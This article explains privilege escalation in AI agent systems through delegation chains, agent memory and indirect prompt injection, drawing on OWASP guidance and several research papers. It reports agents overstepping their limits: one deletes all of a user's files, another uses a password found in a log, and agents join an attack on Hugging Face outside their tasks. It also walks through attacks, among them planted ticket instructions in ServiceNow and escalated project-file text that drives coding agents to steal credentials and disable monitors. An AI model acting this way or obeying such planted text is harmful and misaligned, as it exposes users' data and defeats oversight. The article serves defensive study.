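# Privilege escalation in AI agent systems through delegation chains and agent memory

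## How AI agents get permissions, pass on tasks and remember

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools, which are functions it can call to do things like read a record, send an email or open a lock. Each action needs permission. The model has no rights of its own, so people and companies lend it theirs, and one agent may pass those rights to another. Many agents also keep notes that they read days or weeks later.

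Privilege escalation means gaining the use of rights one was not given. It usually takes a bug or a careless setting in ordinary software, but a request in plain language may be enough in a system of agents. Someone with few rights can sometimes get a request passed from agent to agent until one with more rights acts on it. They can also leave text in an agent's memory for a more privileged session to pick up later. Both methods use features that developers built on purpose, which is a large part of why they are hard to prevent.

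### The loop, and whose rights it uses

A layer of conventional software around the model, called the harness, assembles the model's input, stores its state and runs its tool calls. When an employee asks an office agent to move Thursday's meeting, for example, the harness puts together a block of text containing the developer's standing instructions, the employee's request, a description of each available tool and perhaps some saved notes. It sends the block to the model, which returns more text. If that text has the form of a tool call, such as one to look up Thursday's calendar, the harness runs the call, adds the result to the block and sends everything back to the model. This repeats until the model returns an answer instead of a call.

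The model only produces text. The harness holds the passwords and access tokens, and it sends one of them when it contacts the calendar service. The service checks that credential but doesn't receive the conversation that led to the call, so the access it grants depends largely on whose credential it is. In security engineering, a principal is the person, organisation or program whose rights count when a system decides on access. An agent may act for several principals in a day.

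An agent often uses the user's credential, so it can do whatever the user could do and nothing more. This is reasonably safe as long as nobody else can steer the agent, but sometimes somebody else can. The slide set *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026) describes an exploit called EchoLeak, in which an outsider's email led Microsoft's Copilot assistant to leak data using the victim's permissions.

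An agent may also run with the rights of whoever built it. OWASP, a foundation that publishes guidance on software security, gives an example in AIVSS, its scoring system for agent risks. A developer builds an agent to automate reports and leaves it running with his own elevated permissions. An ordinary business user asks it for data and receives confidential financial records and executive dashboards, unaware that he has exceeded his own permissions.

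Finally, the agent may have a service account, an identity of its own that is not tied to a person. OWASP warns in *Agentic AI* (2025), a guide to threats against agents, that such accounts may lack the oversight that comes with a person's login session. They also tend to have broad permissions. An agent that answers questions for a whole sales department needs access to every record that anyone in the department might ask about, but the account's permissions cannot determine which of those records each user may see. Without a separate check, every user of the agent has the department's combined access.

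### Access control in brief

Most computer systems use access control lists to decide who may do what. Each file or service has a list of the people and programs that may read it, change it or run it. When a program tries to open a file, the operating system looks for the program's identity on the list and allows or refuses the attempt.

A program under this arrangement normally has ambient authority, which means its permissions apply to everything it does, no matter whose request it is serving. For example, a photo viewer on a desktop computer can often open the user's tax returns as well as their photos, because the system checks only whether the user may read the files.

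A capability is an unforgeable token that names a resource and carries the right to use it, like a key stamped with its locker number. A program without a token for a file cannot ask for that file. Teaching slides from the University of Texas at Austin give an everyday example, the file descriptor, which is the handle a program receives for a specific open file.

Least privilege means giving each component only the rights its task needs, whichever mechanism a system uses to grant them. This rule is hard to follow with agents. A payroll program does the same few things every month, and its developers can list them. But a general assistant may need the calendar today and the contracts folder tomorrow, so it is tempting to grant access to both in advance.

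When these controls fail, the result is either vertical or horizontal escalation. Vertical escalation gives someone higher rights than their own, as when a bank's customer gets into the administration pages of the bank's website. Horizontal escalation gives them access to the resources of another user at the same level, as when one customer opens another customer's account. Horizontal escalation is easy to miss when an agent uses a service account that can read every customer's records, because the database doesn't block the agent from fetching the wrong customer's record.

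### The compiler that overwrote the bills

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" about a program that destroyed a company's billing records while doing its job correctly. The company was Tymshare, which sold time on shared computers, and Norm Hardy dates the incident to about 1977.

Tymshare's customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can execute. They could also name a file to receive optional debugging output. Tymshare had set the compiler up to collect statistics on which features of the language people used and write them to a file in a system directory called SYSX. To allow this, the engineers gave the compiler a licence to write files in SYSX. The licence covered the whole directory, which also held the billing file.

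A user who could not open the billing file himself learned its name and gave it to the compiler as the place to write debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system in a request to open the file for writing. The operating system allowed the request because of the compiler's licence, and the debugging output replaced the billing information.

Hardy rejects the obvious repairs. The compiler could block output outside the user's own directory, but people had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could block any name in SYSX, but someone with legitimate access to SYSX might want output there. It could block the billing file by name, but then someone would have to revise the compiler for each new sensitive file. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct when it was written. It became wrong when the engineers added the licence, and to notice this they would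 have had to examine every case where the compiler wrote a file.

In Hardy's account, the underlying problem was that the compiler got authority both from the user who ran it and from the licence Tymshare gave it, and could not specify which to use for a given write. Tymshare tried adding a system call that let a program choose between the two. But some applications soon needed more than two sources of authority, and the company also had kinds of permission other than file access.

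With capabilities, the compiler would hold a token for the statistics file, and the user would give it another token for the file where the debugging output should go. A user with no token for the billing file could not direct the output there. Hardy had a commercial interest in this solution, since he was senior architect at Key Logic, whose KeyKOS operating system used capabilities. His diagnosis of the problem holds up whether or not one accepts capabilities as the solution.

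A confused deputy is a program with legitimate authority that someone without that authority can exploit. OWASP applies the idea to an agent that has higher privileges than its user. If the agent can run database queries and does not check what the user may see, an attacker can get it to run queries that the attacker could never run directly. Hardy's compiler had much the same problem, but it did one fixed thing with the file name it was given. The problem is worse with agents because the model chooses actions based on text from several sources, so an attacker may influence the choice of action as well as its target.

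### How agents hand tasks to one another

Developers often split work among several agents. One of them, the orchestrator, receives the request, divides it into smaller tasks and gives these to specialised agents. In an example from OWASP, one agent plans the release of new software, another monitors performance, and a third reverses the release if something goes wrong. Agents may exchange messages through a common protocol such as Agent2Agent (A2A), and the Model Context Protocol (MCP) gives them a standard way to connect to tools.

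A handover usually begins when the orchestrator's model writes a description of the task. The harness delivers this description to the second agent, which runs its own loop with its own tools and credentials and sends back a result. The orchestrator reads the result as further input and continues. The second agent may hand part of its task to a third. A delegation chain is the whole sequence from the first requester, through one or more agents, to the tool that performs the action.

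When an agent delegates a task, it always passes on the task description. It passes on who first made the request, and what that person is allowed to do, only if a developer arranged for it. The last agent in a chain may therefore receive a request for last quarter's salaries and know only that another agent sent it.

Okta, which sells identity-management software, quotes guidance in which the OpenID Foundation, a standards body for digital identity, says "the true power of an agent ecosystem" lies in long chains of delegation. In the same guidance, the foundation warns that each further handover makes it harder to narrow permissions and to keep the original user accountable.

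### What agents remember

The shortest-lived memory is the current context, the text that the harness sends to the model on each turn of the loop. It contains the conversation so far, the results of tool calls and anything else the harness has added. It normally lasts only until the session ends, but a long session can cover many tasks.

Persistent memory is any information that carries over into later tasks or sessions. It can include notes, such as that a user prefers aisle seats or that a supplier has changed address. Sometimes the model chooses to save a note by calling a tool, and sometimes the harness automatically summarizes a conversation when it ends.

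A retrieval database holds more text than would fit in the model's context, such as company documents, old conversations and support tickets. When a request arrives, the harness searches the database for passages close to it in meaning and adds the best matches to the model's input. The user may never see which passages were added.

Instruction files hold standing directions, such as a software project's rules for naming and testing code. The harness loads them at the start of each session, and the model generally treats them as guidance from someone in charge. An agent with permission to edit the project's files can often edit its own instruction file too.

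A scheduled task is a stored request that the harness starts at a set time, for example to compile a sales summary every Monday morning. It is a form of memory because text that someone wrote in one session sets off actions in a later one. Those actions run with whatever credentials the harness has at that point, quite possibly with no one watching.

The risk in any of these stores depends on who can write to it and who later relies on it. Memory poisoning means placing false or hostile content in an agent's memory so that it affects later behaviour. OWASP describes hypothetical cases. In one, an attacker repeats a false pricing rule to a travel-booking agent until its memory lists chartered flights as free, and the agent then books them without payment. In another, an attacker corrupts the refund policy in a memory shared by several customer-service agents, and agents that never dealt with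 the attacker apply the wrong policy to their own customers.

### Instructions hidden in what an agent reads

An attacker can influence an agent without talking to it. Suppose someone asks an agent to summarise a recipe from a web page. As a joke, the page's author has included a line in tiny print asking any AI that reads it to finish with a remark about penguins. The agent follows that instruction and adds the remark to the end of its summary.

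Indirect prompt injection occurs when an agent follows instructions hidden in material it reads, such as a web page. It works because the harness places the page in the same block of text as the user's request. Labels can mark the page as outside material, and developers can train a model to give such material less weight. But the model still processes all the text together, and nothing in the loop guarantees that it will treat a sentence from the page purely as information. OWASP attributes the problem to a lack of separation between data and instructions in agents.

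For the attack to work, the attacker must be able to put text where the agent will read it, and the model must follow that text. The damage then depends on the tools and credentials the agent can use. The recipe agent could only write a summary, but if it had access to the user's mailbox, the same weakness would let a stranger send email in the user's name. If it could pass tasks to other agents or save notes, the stranger's instruction could spread beyond the agent that first read it.

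### OWASP's names for the problem

OWASP covers privilege escalation through delegation and memory in entries across three documents, but has no single category for it. The documents are the threat guide already mentioned, the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, and version 0.8 of AIVSS. The Top 10 lists the most critical risks, and OWASP (2025) published it on 9 December 2025 after working with more than 100 experts.

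| Document | Category | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Threat guide | T1, Memory Poisoning | False or malicious data in short-term or long-term memory that alters an agent's decisions |
| Threat guide | T3, Privilege Compromise | Unauthorised actions through weak permission management, often inherited roles or misconfiguration |
| Threat guide | T14, Human Attacks on Multi-Agent Systems | Abuse of delegation and trust between agents to gain rights or manipulate operations |
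| Top 10 | ASI03, Identity & Privilege Abuse | Escalation through stored credentials, inherited roles or rights that an agent passed on by mistake |
| Top 10 | ASI06, Memory & Context Poisoning | Planted content in memory, retrieval databases or the current context that steers later behaviour |
| AIVSS | Agent Access Control Violation | Manipulation of an agent's permission system so that the agent exceeds its intended authority |

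The delegation route falls mostly under T3, T14 and ASI03. In one of OWASP's scenarios for T14, an attacker sends a request back and forth between agents that depend on each other, until the system grants access as if an earlier agent had checked the request. For ASI03, Sotiropoulos describes a coding agent whose powerful access token leaks, during a handover, to an orchestrator that should have had fewer rights. An attacker can then make a private code repository public by sending a request to the orchestrator. In AIVSS, OWASP lists Hardy's problem almost unchanged: an agent that isn't allowed to read certain data asks a more privileged agent to fetch it.

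T1 and ASI06 cover the memory route. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, the announcement of the list by Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, cites an attack on the memory of Google's Gemini for ASI06.

The boundaries between OWASP's categories are loose. In its AIVSS document, OWASP matches ASI03 to Agent Access Control Violation and ASI06 to Agent Memory and Context Manipulation, but disclaims a strict one-to-one correspondence. The description of Agent Access Control Violation also mentions the exploitation of memory and conversation history, so a poisoned note that leads a privileged agent to release a file fits both categories. In a December 2025 survey, AIVSS contributors ranked Agent Access Control Violation as the most severe of the ten AIVSS risks. That ranking records expert opinion rather than a count of incidents, and the average scores for the ten risks were fairly close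 together.

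## What counts as privilege escalation when an agent acts for someone

OWASP's categories describe kinds of risk but do not specify when a particular action by an agent is an escalation. For ordinary software the test is fairly simple. An action is an escalation if it goes beyond what the requester is authorised to do. *Detecting Privilege Escalation in Polyglot Microservices via Agentic Program Analysis* (2026) distinguishes this authorisation from authentication, which confirms who the requester is.

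When an agent acts for someone, it is less clear whose authorisation counts, because the credential may not be the user's and the text that led to the action may come from a third party. Some researchers compare the action with what the people behind it were allowed to do, which is closest to the ordinary meaning of privilege escalation. Others compare it with what the task needed, which measures overreach more generally. A third approach tracks how much authority the model gives to a piece of text, which identifies one cause of overreach.

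### Doing more than the task needs

*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) starts from the principle of least privilege and treats any action beyond the minimum needed to fulfil the user's intent as an escalation.

They define an action as a tool call with particular arguments or a message to another agent. A round of execution starts with a query, q, and ends when the agents produce no more actions.

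T_q is the smallest set of actions that resolves the query. An escalation has occurred if

∃ S_i, a, τ_a : τ_a ∉ T_q

In words, some agent (a) produces an action (τ_a) outside the minimal set (T_q) at some step of the round (S_i). An action includes its arguments, so if a user asks for the March report to go to Priya and the agent sends it to Paul, the action is outside T_q even though the agent used the right tool.

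The definition covers hostile text from users, tool results, retrieval databases and other agents, as well as unauthorised actions by agents from outside developers. In an attack that Ji and colleagues demonstrated, a search agent gets a smart-lock agent to open a front door. This meets the definition because searching the web doesn't require opening the door.

They assume that the tools come from a trusted supplier and that an agent working alone is trustworthy, although a system of several agents may include some with hostile instructions from their developers. They also assume that agents do not escalate their privileges unless hostile input from outside prompts them to.

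The main difficulty with the definition is that nobody knows T_q when the agent starts work. Ji and colleagues call it "oracle-defined", meaning that an all-knowing observer would have to supply it, and they acknowledge that this makes defence hard. If a manager asks why a supplier hasn't been paid, the agent may have to read the invoice, then the contract, then the bank details, and it can tell whether it needs the next document only after reading the previous one. There may also be several minimal sets. If the supplier's phone number is in both the contacts list and an old email, either lookup would do, and the formula doesn't specify which one is allowed.

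The definition is therefore most useful in a benchmark, where the designer can write down the correct actions for each task beforehand. SEAgent, the defence Ji and colleagues built, applies rules about how information may flow between agents and tools instead of trying to compute T_q.

If escalation means doing more than the minimum a task requires, harmless extra steps count too. An agent asked only to book a room might check its capacity first, and another might read a file twice to be sure of a figure. If the user was entitled to see the capacity and the file, neither agent escalated in the ordinary sense. Counting every unneeded step as an escalation would make a careful agent look worse than a careless one.

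The definition can also miss real escalations, which is a more serious problem. T_q comes from the request, so even a request that the user had no right to make has a minimal set. Ji and colleagues describe a smart home in which the owner and guests share an agent, and guests may not open the front door. If a guest asks the agent to open it, the request requires opening the door, so the definition does not count the action as an escalation.

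The researchers clearly regard it as an escalation when a guest gets the agent to open the door. In their test, however, they combined the guest's text with an owner's harmless request to read some messages, so they could judge the door opening against the owner's request. For the definition to cover a guest who simply asks the agent to open the door, the observer who supplies T_q would have to leave out anything the requester may not do. The definition would then depend on a check of the requester's rights that it does not state.

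### Doing more than the requester may do

An authority test states the rights openly. An agent may perform an action only if the action lies in

rights(requester) ∩ rights(agent) ∩ scope(task)

The symbol ∩ means that the action must belong to all three sets. OWASP similarly recommends that developers limit what an agent may do on behalf of users and confirm that the user who submitted a prompt is authorised to perform the requested action.

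Suppose a company has a help-desk agent, and the rights are as follows.

| Action | Clerk | Administrator | Help-desk agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up a name in the staff directory | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reset the clerk's password | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reset the finance director's password | No | Yes | Yes |
| Delete an account | No | Yes | No |

The clerk forgets her password and asks for a reset. The scope of this task is {look up a name, reset the clerk's password}. She and the agent each have the right to do both, so the agent can go ahead.

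Next the clerk asks the agent to reset the finance director's password. The scope is now {look up a name, reset the director's password}. Her own rights are {look up a name, reset the clerk's password}, so the intersection is {look up a name}. The agent has the right to reset the director's password, and a password system that checked only the agent's credential would allow the reset. The authority test rules out the reset because the clerk lacks that right, but the minimal-set definition would permit it because she asked for it.

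If the administrator makes the same request, the reset is allowed. If he asks the agent to delete an account, he has the right to do so but the agent doesn't, so he must do it himself. If he asks the agent to reset the clerk's password and it resets the director's by mistake, the action is within his rights and the agent's but outside the task.

Someone still has to set the scope before the work begins, which is the same kind of problem as finding T_q. But the scope can be fairly loose because it is an upper limit. "Whatever is needed to restore access for the person named in the ticket" would be enough here, and under that scope an unnecessary directory lookup would not count as an escalation.

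### When someone else wrote the text

Now suppose the administrator asks the agent to handle the morning's support tickets. In one of them, the clerk asks for a reset of the finance director's password. The requester is the administrator, who has the right to reset it. The agent also has that right, and handling tickets is its task. The reset passes the authority test, but it lets the clerk use a right she doesn't have.

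Buckley and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Conflux*, address this by counting everyone who influenced the action. Let I(a) be the set of principals whose information reached action a, and let P_t(u, a) mean that principal u may perform a at time t. The action is an escalation if

∃ u ∈ I(a) : ¬P_t(u, a)

Under this definition, an action is privilege escalation if at least one of the people who influenced it lacks permission for it. The authority test then uses the rights that all these people share instead of rights(requester). Both the administrator and the clerk influenced the handling of the ticket, so the agent may reset the clerk's password but not the director's. Applying the test doesn't require knowing whether the ticket was an attack or an honest mistake.

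Buckley and Schroeder de Witt also prove that the text alone cannot show whether an action is authorised. A model can receive exactly the same words and user request whether a document came from someone authorised for the action or from an attacker. A fixed rule that considers only the words and the request must give the same answer in both cases, so it either lets the attacker's action through or blocks an authorised person. Information about who wrote the document therefore has to come from outside the model.

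The definition is strict. In an example from the paper, Ava asks an agent to update a customer record with a status from a report that Ben wrote. The agent can do this only if both of them have permission to update the record. If Ben is an outside contractor without that permission, the agent must refuse, even though Ava could read the report and enter the status herself. People with authority routinely act on information from people without it, but the definition doesn't let Ava take responsibility for what Ben wrote. She would have to give him permission to update the record.

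The set of allowed actions can only shrink as the agent reads text by more people. An agent that opens a stranger's web page early may be unable to finish its task. It may succeed if it performs the sensitive action before opening the page, since the page can't have influenced an earlier action. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt accept that their rule can block legitimate tasks and claim only that it prevents escalation.

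Even that claim requires an accurate record of everyone whose text influenced the model. The permissions also apply to kinds of action, so someone with permission to make payments passes the test whatever the amount or recipient, unless a separate rule checks those details. An attacker who uses an agent to do harm that their own permissions already allowed has not escalated privileges.

### Text that gains authority with the model

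The harness labels each part of the model's input by its source, such as system message, user message or tool output. AI developers train models to use these labels when instructions conflict, and the resulting ranking is called the instruction hierarchy. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to a 2024 proposal by Wallace and colleagues that ranked system messages first, then user messages, then tool output. OpenAI later added a level between system and user for developers who build products on its models.

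Guo and colleagues describe the ranking as a process of narrowing. Every possible response is acceptable at first, the system message rules some out, and each lower-ranked source can then rule out more. The model should ignore any instruction that would leave no acceptable response. For example, if the system message forbids revealing a PIN and the user asks for it, no response can satisfy both, so the model should refuse. If the user asks for an answer in French, the model can do that and still keep the PIN secret.

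OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, ranks tool output and quoted text last, with "No Authority" by default. The model should ignore instructions in them unless a higher-ranked instruction gives them authority, as when a user asks an agent to follow the steps in a file.

Training makes models better at this, but not perfect. Guo and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-5-Mini on conflicting instructions, where a second model wrote the lower-ranked message and kept revising it to find weaknesses. A short program checked whether GPT-5-Mini still obeyed the higher-ranked instruction. Its average robustness across 16 benchmarks rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. Against human testers who adapted their attacks, it rose from 63.8% to 88.2%, so roughly one attack in eight still worked.

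*IH-Benchmark* (2026) describes prompt injection as a failure of the instruction hierarchy, because lower-ranked text makes the model act against higher-ranked text. But a model can follow the hierarchy correctly and still obey an attacker. OpenAI specifies that the application, not the model, sets the labels that determine how the model ranks text. If the application gives an attacker's text the wrong label, the model may rank it too high and obey it.

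This can happen in an ordinary handover. An agent reads a file through a tool and includes part of it in a task for a second agent. The harness then gives the task to the second agent as a user message. In *When Context Gets Root*, He, Chen and colleagues (2026) call this instruction privilege escalation. They put text on three levels:

tool < user < system-effective

The system-effective level includes system messages, developer messages and any other text that the harness places above the user's. Let P(c) be the level at which a piece of content c first enters the agent, and let P_har(c) be the level at which the harness later presents it. The content has escalated if

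P_har(c) > P(c)

Text from a file has therefore escalated if it comes back as a user message or ends up in another agent's standing instructions, even if no harmful action follows. The text gains influence over the model, which may then misuse whatever access it has. Nobody's access to files or services changes, because those systems never receive the labels.

The initial level of a piece of text depends on how it enters. A project file normally enters at the tool level, when the agent opens it with a tool. But the coding harness Codex loads a file called AGENTS.md as user-level text, and another harness, Kimi, loads a file of the same name at the system-effective level. If an attacker edited one of these files, their text would start at that higher level. This would not count as an escalation under this definition because the text never rises, although the attacker would have just as much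 influence as if it had.

Giving an instruction a higher label doesn't guarantee that a model will obey it either. *Position, Role or Label?* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested 14 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, on sets of instructions that no single reply could satisfy. In one case, five sources each demanded a different way of writing the same field name. The position of an instruction mattered a great deal. When two conflicting instructions were in the same message, the models followed the first in 72% to 95% of the replies that followed either one.

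When a policy at the start of the system message conflicted with later instructions, the Qwen models usually followed the later instructions. OpenAI's gpt-oss models mostly obeyed the policy when they acted. But in tasks where they chose tools or wrote files, all 14 models followed the policy less often when it came in a genuine system or developer message than when the same words came in a labelled user message. The largest commercial models may behave differently, but Laddha and colleagues give good reason not to treat a message's label as a reliable measure of its influence.

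### The experiment on coding agents

He and colleagues tested whether escalated text can lead to real harm. They tried to achieve 13 objectives on each of six harnesses for coding agents, including stealing credentials, deleting an application's database, shutting down a security monitor and taking remote control of the machine. Every attack started in project files that the agent read while setting up a harmless to-do application. The malicious code was in plain text, so the model could have recognised it.

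For comparison, the researchers tested three existing attack techniques that leave the hostile text at the tool level. They allowed up to ten attempts per objective in both conditions. The table shows the results when the harness ran every command without review. For the existing techniques, it shows only the one that did best on each harness.

| Harness | Model | Objectives reached, text at tool level | Objectives reached, text raised to user level | Success per attempt with raised text |
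|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Opus 4.8 | 0 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 31.7% |
| Codex | GPT-5.5 | 0 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 100% |
| Gemini CLI | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 7 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 61.7% |
| Qwen Code | Qwen3.7 Max | 1 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 61.7% |
| Kimi | Kimi 3 | 0 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 64.9% |
| OpenCode | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 72.5% |

The perfect scores are partly due to repeated tries. On Claude Code, the 13 successes took about 41 attempts. An attack that works 31.7% of the time has about a 98% chance of working at least once in ten independent tries. Such an attack still matters in practice because an attacker can plant text in many projects and wait.

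Most failed attacks failed before the text gained a higher level. Once it had, the attack succeeded at least 96% of the time on every harness. This suggests that the main obstacle was getting the first agent to pass the text on, and that the second agent rarely stopped the attack.

The comparison with existing techniques is weaker evidence than the table suggests. The models often recognised the existing techniques as attacks, whereas the researchers designed the new attacks for these harnesses and used a different version for Claude Code because it was more likely to treat inputs as suspicious. The gap between the columns therefore reflects the design of the attacks as well as the change of level. A better control would have kept the new wording and changed only the label.

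One of the study's preliminary cases comes closer to that. An agent running GPT-5.5 in Codex read a request to start a server with an obvious backdoor, inspected the server's code and refused. When it passed the request to a second agent running the same model, that agent received it as a user message and started the server. The label probably mattered, but the second agent also had not inspected the code, which may explain some of the difference.

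The researchers also raised hostile text to the system-effective level. When that text described the harmful behaviour openly and commands ran without review, OpenCode's agent carried out all 13 objectives, Codex's and Kimi's seven each, and Claude Code's none. An instruction's content evidently still affects whether some models follow it, even when it has a high rank.

Three of the harnesses offer automated permission review, in which a model approves or blocks each proposed action. The raised text misled the reviewers too, and the attacks on these harnesses again reached all 13 objectives.

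He and colleagues did not test any defence designed for this kind of escalation. One obvious defence is for the harness to keep the original label when it hands text to another agent. But if the second agent's whole task then arrives labelled as untrusted tool output, the agent may refuse legitimate work. The experiment does not show whether a harness could keep the labels accurate without making delegation useless.

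### Where the definitions disagree

OWASP's reporting agent used its developer's permissions to give a business user confidential records. If it fetched only what the user asked for, it did nothing outside T_q. The user's message entered at the user level and stayed there. Only the authority test detects the problem, because the user had no right to the records. In its threat guide, OWASP calls it "implicit privilege escalation" when agents perform unauthorised operations after inheriting excessive permissions from a user's session or a service token.

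In the authority test, rights(requester) must include whatever a person is allowed to do through a service, because many services exist to do things that people can't do for themselves. The clerk cannot write to the password database, but she is entitled to a password reset. Hardy's compiler wrote usage statistics to a directory closed to ordinary users, as Tymshare intended. If rights(requester) included only the files a person can open directly, every service of this kind would be an escalation. Whether the reporting agent's access is an escalation therefore depends on whether the developer meant to share his access to confidential records or simply left his permissions in place.

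An authorised user may also be deceived. In another test by Ji and colleagues, a homeowner asks the agent to give her daughter access to the front door and tells it that the daughter's ID is in a recent message. An attacker has added text to the message, and the agent gives access to the attacker's ID instead. The test was against CaMeL, a defence that fixes the order of tool calls before the agent reads any untrusted text. The agent made the right calls in the right order but used the wrong ID.

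The homeowner has the right to give anyone access, and giving access was the task, so the call passes the simple authority test unless the scope specifies the correct ID. T_q includes the arguments of each call, so the wrong ID falls outside it, but only someone who already knew the daughter's ID could tell. The attacker's text stayed at the tool level throughout, so it did not escalate in He and colleagues' sense.

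The definition from Buckley and Schroeder de Witt covers this attack if the system has recorded the attacker as an author, because the attacker influenced the action and had no right to give anyone access. But the daughter presumably has no such right either. If she wrote the original message, the agent would have to refuse that honest request too, and the homeowner would need to enter the ID herself. If the attacker then tricked the homeowner into typing the wrong ID, she would be using her own rights because of a false belief, which is better described as fraud than as privilege escalation.

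A test that considers one action at a time can also miss harm from a combination of actions. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) defines "semantic privilege escalation" as a series of individually authorised tool calls whose combined effect goes beyond the intended scope. Suppose an agent is allowed to read personnel files and edit the company's public website. Someone asks it to update the staff page, and it publishes everyone's home address. If the requester was entitled to do both operations, checking each call would reveal nothing wrong. To prevent this, the scope would have to describe acceptable outcomes as well as acceptable calls, and outcomes are much harder for software to check.

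Finally, an agent may overstep without an attacker. OpenAI gives the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and an assistant that deletes all the files. The deletion goes beyond what the user wanted, so it falls outside T_q and outside any sensible scope. But the user had the right to delete those files, and nobody else gained access to anything. The agent misused rights it legitimately had, but under the definition from Buckley and Schroeder de Witt there was no escalation, because the only person who influenced the action was authorised to perform it.

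An agent may also take access that nobody gave it, for example by finding a password in a log file and using it to finish a job. The authority test counts this as an escalation whether or not anyone was attacking. T_q would exclude it too if the job could be done some other way, but an analysis that assumes agents escalate only in response to hostile input would miss it. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) casts doubt on that assumption. It reports that about 700 OpenAI agents joined other agents in attacking the AI platform Hugging Face, without any outside attacker and despite recognising that this was outside their assigned tasks. A filter that searches an agent's input for hostile instructions may find nothing in such a case, whereas a check on the agent's rights works the same way whatever led it to act.

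## How a request gains authority as it passes between agents

A system can check permissions at every step and still fail if it checks the wrong person's permissions. Aaron Costello, then a researcher at the security company AppOmni, showed this in November 2025 with Now Assist, the AI agents in ServiceNow's software for help desks and other office work. In his test, a user who could only file tickets obtained the contents of a ticket that the user had no permission to read.

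Costello uses the term "second-order prompt injection" for an attack in which someone hides instructions in material that one agent reads, and that agent enlists a more capable agent to carry them out.

### Two tickets and two agents

Costello gave an administrator two of ServiceNow's ready-made agents. One read and summarised incident tickets to categorise them. The other could read, create and update tickets and many related records. He also created an ordinary user who could file tickets but not read other people's.

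As the ordinary user, Costello filed a ticket whose description contained instructions for any agent that read it to copy the contents of a particular restricted ticket into this one, with help from other agents if necessary. When the administrator set the categorising agent to work on the new ticket, it followed the instructions. It could not make the change itself, so ServiceNow's software found an agent that could, the record-management agent. That agent copied the restricted text into the user's ticket, where the user read it.

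| Step | Whose rights applied | What the system did not establish |
|---|---|---|
| The user files a ticket | The user's | Whether the ticket contained instructions for agents |
| The categorising agent reads it | The administrator's | Whether those instructions came from the administrator |
| The software brings in the record-management agent | The administrator's | Whether the new task served the administrator's request |
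| That agent reads the restricted ticket | The administrator's | Whether the author of the instructions could read it |
| It copies the text into the user's ticket | The administrator's | Whether everyone who could read the user's ticket could also read the restricted one |
| The user opens his own ticket | The user's | Where the new text had come from |

Now Assist agents normally run with the rights of the person who started the interaction. The user's words therefore gained most of their authority at the second step, when they entered a session that had an administrator's rights, before any agent had handed anything over. The categorising agent could do little with those rights except summarise, and the handover supplied the tools it lacked.

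The access check on the restricted ticket worked as designed. It confirmed that the administrator could read the ticket, but it didn't take into account the person whose instructions the agent was following. The rule from Buckley and Schroeder de Witt, which takes into account everyone who influenced an action, would have stopped the agent from reading the ticket.

In other tests, Costello used more complex instructions to get an agent to give a user the administrator role. He also got agents to email records to an outside address when the software could send email. The harm depended on the tools available to the agents that the first agent could reach.

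### The settings behind the attack

Three defaults let the agents find each other. Both language models that customers could choose supported agent discovery, which searches for a suitable helper. The software put agents into the same team if an administrator published them to the same chat channel. It also marked every published agent as discoverable. According to AppOmni, administrators often did not realise that the software had grouped the agents.

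The attack also needed tools that ran without human approval. Customers can set each tool to run autonomously or under supervision, where a person must approve the action first. A separate system setting, off by default, overrides this choice. If an administrator turns it on, any agent with at least one autonomous tool runs all its tools autonomously, including those that someone deliberately marked as supervised.

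ServiceNow told Costello that the behaviour was intended, and it updated its documentation to explain the risks. Costello also told The Hacker News, a security news site, "It isn't a bug in the AI; it's expected behavior," and he blamed the default settings.

The company's answer is a reasonable defence of the feature, since customers want agents that can find help. It is a weaker defence of the defaults, because a customer who doesn't know that two agents share a team can't judge whether they should. AppOmni sells a product that monitors ServiceNow agents for this kind of attack, so it has an interest in the problem seeming serious. Costello's test proves that the attack path existed, but he did not report how often the attack failed, so the test doesn't show how reliable it was.

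### Four premises and the fixes that remove them

The attack depends on four premises.

1. The first agent reads text from an untrusted author and follows instructions in it.
2. A second agent carries out what the first one asks.
3. The second agent can do something that the author is not allowed to do.
4. Nobody checks where the request came from before the second agent acts.

If all four premises hold, the author can use a right that nobody gave them. A defence therefore needs to make only one premise false, but it has to do so reliably.

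ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection targets the first premise. It was on throughout Costello's tests and did not stop the attack. Hostile instructions are hard to filter out of support tickets because tickets are full of legitimate requests for action.

Turning off discovery removes the second premise, because the categorising agent then has no other agent to ask. Costello recommends a less drastic approach, which is to create separate teams that each contain only the agents needed for one kind of task, so that an agent that reads tickets from strangers cannot reach one that edits records. This works well unless a task needs both kinds of agent.

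The third premise fails if the second agent holds only the rights justified by its task and by the people whose instructions it follows. In the ServiceNow case, the record-management agent would have been limited to tickets the ordinary user could read, at least while it was acting on his text. Narrower credentials at each handover can enforce this limit even when every model in the chain has been fooled.

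Supervised tools address the fourth premise by requiring a person to approve the action. The administrator in Costello's test could have refused the copying. But a request to update a ticket looks routine to someone working on tickets, and he would need to notice that the request came from the ticket itself. AppOmni also recommends monitoring for agents that stray from their original task, but this addresses none of the four premises unless it can stop the action in time.

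### When the first agent is hostile

In the smart-lock attack by Ji and colleagues, a user installs a web-browsing application from an outside developer, and it comes with a search agent. The developer has instructed the agent, in standing directions the user cannot see, to have the front door unlocked before each search, so nobody has to deceive this first agent.

The test used a system in which each agent's messages go to all the others. When the user searched for something, the search agent broadcast a request to unlock the door. It had no access to the lock, but the smart-lock agent did and carried out the request.

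A filter that looks for hostile text in web pages would miss this instruction, because it arrived with the software. Ji and colleagues also made the attack work with a benign search agent by planting the instruction in a page it retrieved. They reproduced the attacks on other systems, including one where agents message each other directly, so the broadcast was not essential. These demonstrations did not include success rates.

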